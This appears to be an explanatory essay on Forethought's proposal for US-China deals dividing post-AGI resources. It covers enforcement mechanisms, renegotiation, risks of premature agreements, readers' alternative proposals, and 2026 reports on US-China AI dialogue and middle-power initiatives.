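A reader of Forethought's newsletter summary *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* commented that powerful parties have often broken their deals. Forethought accepts that this is a serious problem. Sanctions and a bad reputation may deter a government from breaking an ordinary treaty, but they do little to deter one that can take everything by breaking it.

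The risk aversion that makes the deal attractive also makes it somewhat easier to enforce. Suppose a government has 5,000 units under an equal split, and would have 10,000 if it broke the agreement and succeeded, or 1 if it tried and failed. With logarithmic utility, it would break the agreement only if it were more than 92.5% confident of success. With square-root utility, about 70% would be enough. Inspectors and rivals would only have to keep its confidence below the threshold, but a government that has secretly built a decisive lead may well be 95% confident.

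Forethought suggests several ways to prevent this. The two powers could agree to grow in proportion, so that neither gets too far ahead, and to retaliate against small violations. This works only if each can observe the other's capabilities, no single violation is decisive, and both value future cooperation. In the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union verified limits on nuclear weapons with satellites and inspections, and limited missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. By analogy, each power might deliberately leave the other able to disable its AI systems. Proportional growth would also be hard to maintain if the economies would otherwise grow at different rates, as in the earlier example of A at 12% and B at 8%, because the faster one would have to hold back or share the difference.

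The powers could instead give AI systems authority to retaliate automatically, or to damage their own country's assets if its leaders broke the agreement. These systems could match the punishment to the violation, unlike the "Dead Hand", a Soviet Cold War system for launching a nuclear response. The weakness is that each government would have to verify that its rival's system would really punish the rival.

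Another option is a jointly built military force, run by AI systems bound to the treaty and strong enough to deter either side. Human governments have never trusted anyone with such a force, because whoever captured it would rule. Forethought thinks AI systems whose motives both powers had designed and checked might avoid this problem. The powers could also merge some functions, as European Union members did with trade policy and competition rules, until a break would hurt both.

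Forethought is "fairly unsure" whether this would work, but more hopeful than not. Timing seems to be the greatest difficulty. The surplus is largest before anyone has much of a lead, when the AI systems meant to enforce the agreement are still new or do not exist. A government would have to commit to a division and trust that both sides would build the means of enforcing it later, when the leader had less reason to cooperate.

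### Renegotiating once power has shifted

The United States and China could reduce the risk of signing an agreement by limiting it to resources that will be useful in the next 20 years or so, and agreeing to renegotiate near the end of that period. Forethought thinks the Antarctic Treaty's review clause may have made that treaty acceptable to governments that did not know what the continent was worth. But if either the United States or China is much stronger when they renegotiate, the new terms will reflect its strength. Knowing this, both might spend the last years of the agreement racing for a better bargaining position.

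The paper's example can be used to estimate what the two sides lose by deferring. Suppose the odds are even today, and by the time of the renegotiation one side, equally likely to be either, has a 99% chance of winning. If they then split the surplus evenly, one side gets 9,560 units and the other 440. Today, that prospect is worth as much to each side as a guaranteed 2,052 units. This is about twenty times better than the race, but less than half of what each could get by agreeing on a permanent split now. Both sides therefore have reason today to prefer the permanent split, although whichever side turns out to be stronger would have got more by deferring.

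A time limit is still useful if the governments have little idea what they are dividing. They could make the percentages permanent and let other terms expire, which would preserve the insurance and let them change rules that turned out badly.

### Signing before people understand what they own

The main objection Forethought considers is that people would make enormous decisions before they are wise enough, and a party might later see that its reasoning was bad even given what it could have known. Societies stop children from signing long-term employment contracts for this reason. Regret alone doesn't prove that a deal was a mistake, since someone who buys fire insurance and never has a fire may wish they had saved the money.

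Forethought illustrates the danger with Russia in the 1990s, where the government gave every citizen an equal number of vouchers, each representing a share of national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums. A few insiders became extremely rich. The vouchers were probably not the only cause, because in 1995 the government also let a few bankers acquire cheap stakes in some of the country's largest oil and metal companies. But the case shows that an equal distribution may not last if people can sell their shares before they know what they are worth.

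A deal can produce unequal results even when everyone understands its terms. Besides the deal between great powers, Forethought describes private deals between people who differ in how much risk they can bear. Annie and Bob each have an equal chance of owning 100 units or 10, depending on how rich society becomes. Annie cares only about her average holdings, while Bob has logarithmic utility. He agrees to pay her 30 units if society becomes rich, and she agrees to pay him 8 if it does not. Both prefer this to no deal, but Annie now has 66 units on average and Bob has 44, although they started as equals. In practice, the person who can bear more risk is often already richer.

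Forethought's proposed guardrails are mostly meant for private deals like this one:

- Only people who could show that they understood a deal would be allowed to make it, though a test of wisdom would be hard to agree on.
- Courts or AI arbitrators could cancel deals that were unreasonable when people made them. Courts already do this in extreme cases, such as when one party signed under duress.
- A cap could stop anyone from staking more than, say, 10% of their eventual claim on future resources.
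- Rules could restrict what the winners do with the resources, for example by forbidding weapons.

A cap could also suit the great powers. Suppose the two sides have even odds of winning, and each promises to give the other 10% of the 10,000 units if it wins. The winner would keep 9,000 and the loser would have about 1,000. Today each side would value that prospect as much as 3,000 guaranteed units, compared with 100 for the unrestricted race. A promise of only 1% would raise the value from 100 to about 1,000. So if the logarithmic assumption is even roughly right, a small commitment would give each side much of the insurance it wants. The winner would also gain little by breaking such a promise, though nobody could stop it.

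### Agreeing on something other than shares

*Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (Forethought and finm, 2026) summarised the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, where several readers proposed alternatives. One commenter, OscarD, thought that dividing the universe into two camps risked war, threats and wasteful competition. He suggested that the two countries build a single superintelligence together and give each some influence over its decisions, or agree only on a process of moral reflection for it to follow. Each government presumably believes that honest reflection would vindicate its own system, so both might expect to gain more from such reflection than from a fixed split. A joint system would also remove much of the enforcement problem. But the countries would still have to bargain over how much influence each had, and whoever controlled the data centres might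 be able to change the system later.

Michael Dickens replied that if the two countries could cooperate this closely, he would much prefer them to agree not to build superintelligence until there was a broad consensus on how to do it safely. A pause would also help with distribution, because each country's odds of leading would change more slowly and the two would have longer to agree on shares. The odds might still change, since each country could keep building chip factories and power stations during the pause.

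Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested that the powers should agree only on general principles and trust wiser actors in the future to apply them fairly. Contract law already has modest versions of this, in which people commit now to accept a decision that someone will make later with better information. The parties can oblige each other to act reasonably without defining "reasonably", promise to renegotiate under certain conditions, or accept an arbitrator's decision. Courts sometimes release them when circumstances change drastically, such as when a wartime blackout makes a rented neon sign useless.

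This flexibility is appealing in an agreement about life after AGI, since nobody can list everything that might happen. But it also lets a powerful party interpret its obligations away, and a country that had won a decisive strategic advantage might choose who interprets them. A weaker party is probably safer insisting on fixed percentages than relying on principles, though it could accept flexible wording on questions nobody can answer yet, such as what counts as a resource or whether digital people have claims of their own.

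### Where the American and Chinese talks stand

The United States and China are talking about AI, but not about dividing anything. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that they held their first AI dialogue during trade consultations in September. 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led it.

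After Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, both governments announced a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a direct channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one calls AI "Super Intelligence". The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The investor Stephen Wu points out in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that the effect of the incident channel will depend on details such as what counts as an incident and who answers at each end.

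In a speech on November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said the leaders agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

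The commitment is thin so far. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a broader version from the Chinese state news agency, in which Xi urged both countries to keep AI under human control. According to the Taiwanese report, the governments set the next round of the dialogue for November 27.

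The United States is trying to widen its lead. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in overseas data centres. Chips and export controls remained in dispute after the leaders met (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Bessent said that Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind". In Forethought's example, a government that believes it is that far ahead will demand most of the resources, and will refuse an equal split if it is sure enough of winning.

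Confidence can also make limited talks easier. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times, said that Trump's belief in an American lead gives him more leeway to approve discussions about AI. But Chan considers a "grand bargain" very unlikely for the foreseeable future. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, said in early December that the United States seeks strategic stability with China while insisting on "a favorable balance of power" in the Indo-Pacific. That aim would be hard to reconcile with an agreement to grow in equal proportion, but not with an uneven split.

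The talks may still matter for a later deal. Forethought's proposal to grow in proportion works only if each side can observe the other's capabilities, and regularly exchanging testing methods and reporting incidents would be a small step towards that. The two militaries are also negotiating a memorandum on preventing accidents. According to The Korea Times, progress has been slow, partly because officials in the American administration disagree. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariffs are likely to take priority.

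### Countries that cannot win

In Forethought's example, a country with no chance of a decisive strategic advantage has an expected utility of 0, so it would accept anything above 1 unit. If the United States and China had even odds and needed this country's consent, and all three split the surplus equally, it would get about 3,267 units. But the United States and China can share the 10,000 units without its consent, so it could claim nothing under the later version of Gauthier's rule, where nobody can claim more than they add.

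A voluntary deal may hurt outsiders if it divides something they also have a claim to, which casts doubt on Forethought's argument that such deals improve the prospects of everyone who signs and hurt nobody else. If two countries agreed to divide the stars between them, they would be taking what every other country has an equal right to use, given the Outer Space Treaty's ban on appropriation. Outsiders might still prefer two powers to one, because they could play the two off against each other or move from one system to the other. But in the seabed talks, the superpowers' interests were so similar that their rivalry did little for anyone else.

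The two powers would give up little by sharing with other countries early. If they set aside 1,000 of the 10,000 units for everyone else at even odds, each would still have 4,500, which is 45 times what the race is worth to it. At 99:1 the whole surplus is only 879 units, so no deal could set aside 1,000 and still leave both powers better off than racing. Countries that cannot win therefore share the trailing power's interest in an early deal, and they are much more likely to be included while the odds are close.

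Other countries would still need a way into the talks. Those that supply essential chip equipment could ask for a share in return for their cooperation, and others can try to organise. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants to use Britain's coming G20 presidency to agree a pact on AI safety at a summit in Manchester next November, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek account of a Politico report. A person familiar with the plan said success would be a huge victory for middle powers, but it would need American and Chinese approval. At Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

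Xi has made developing countries a different offer. He warned in July that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices" and has since proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, Russia and India, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Open models could give a poor country much better advisers for a founding convention, but they would not give it a claim to any of the resources. If the country came to depend on a single supplier for updates and computing power, that supplier would also have a new way to threaten it.
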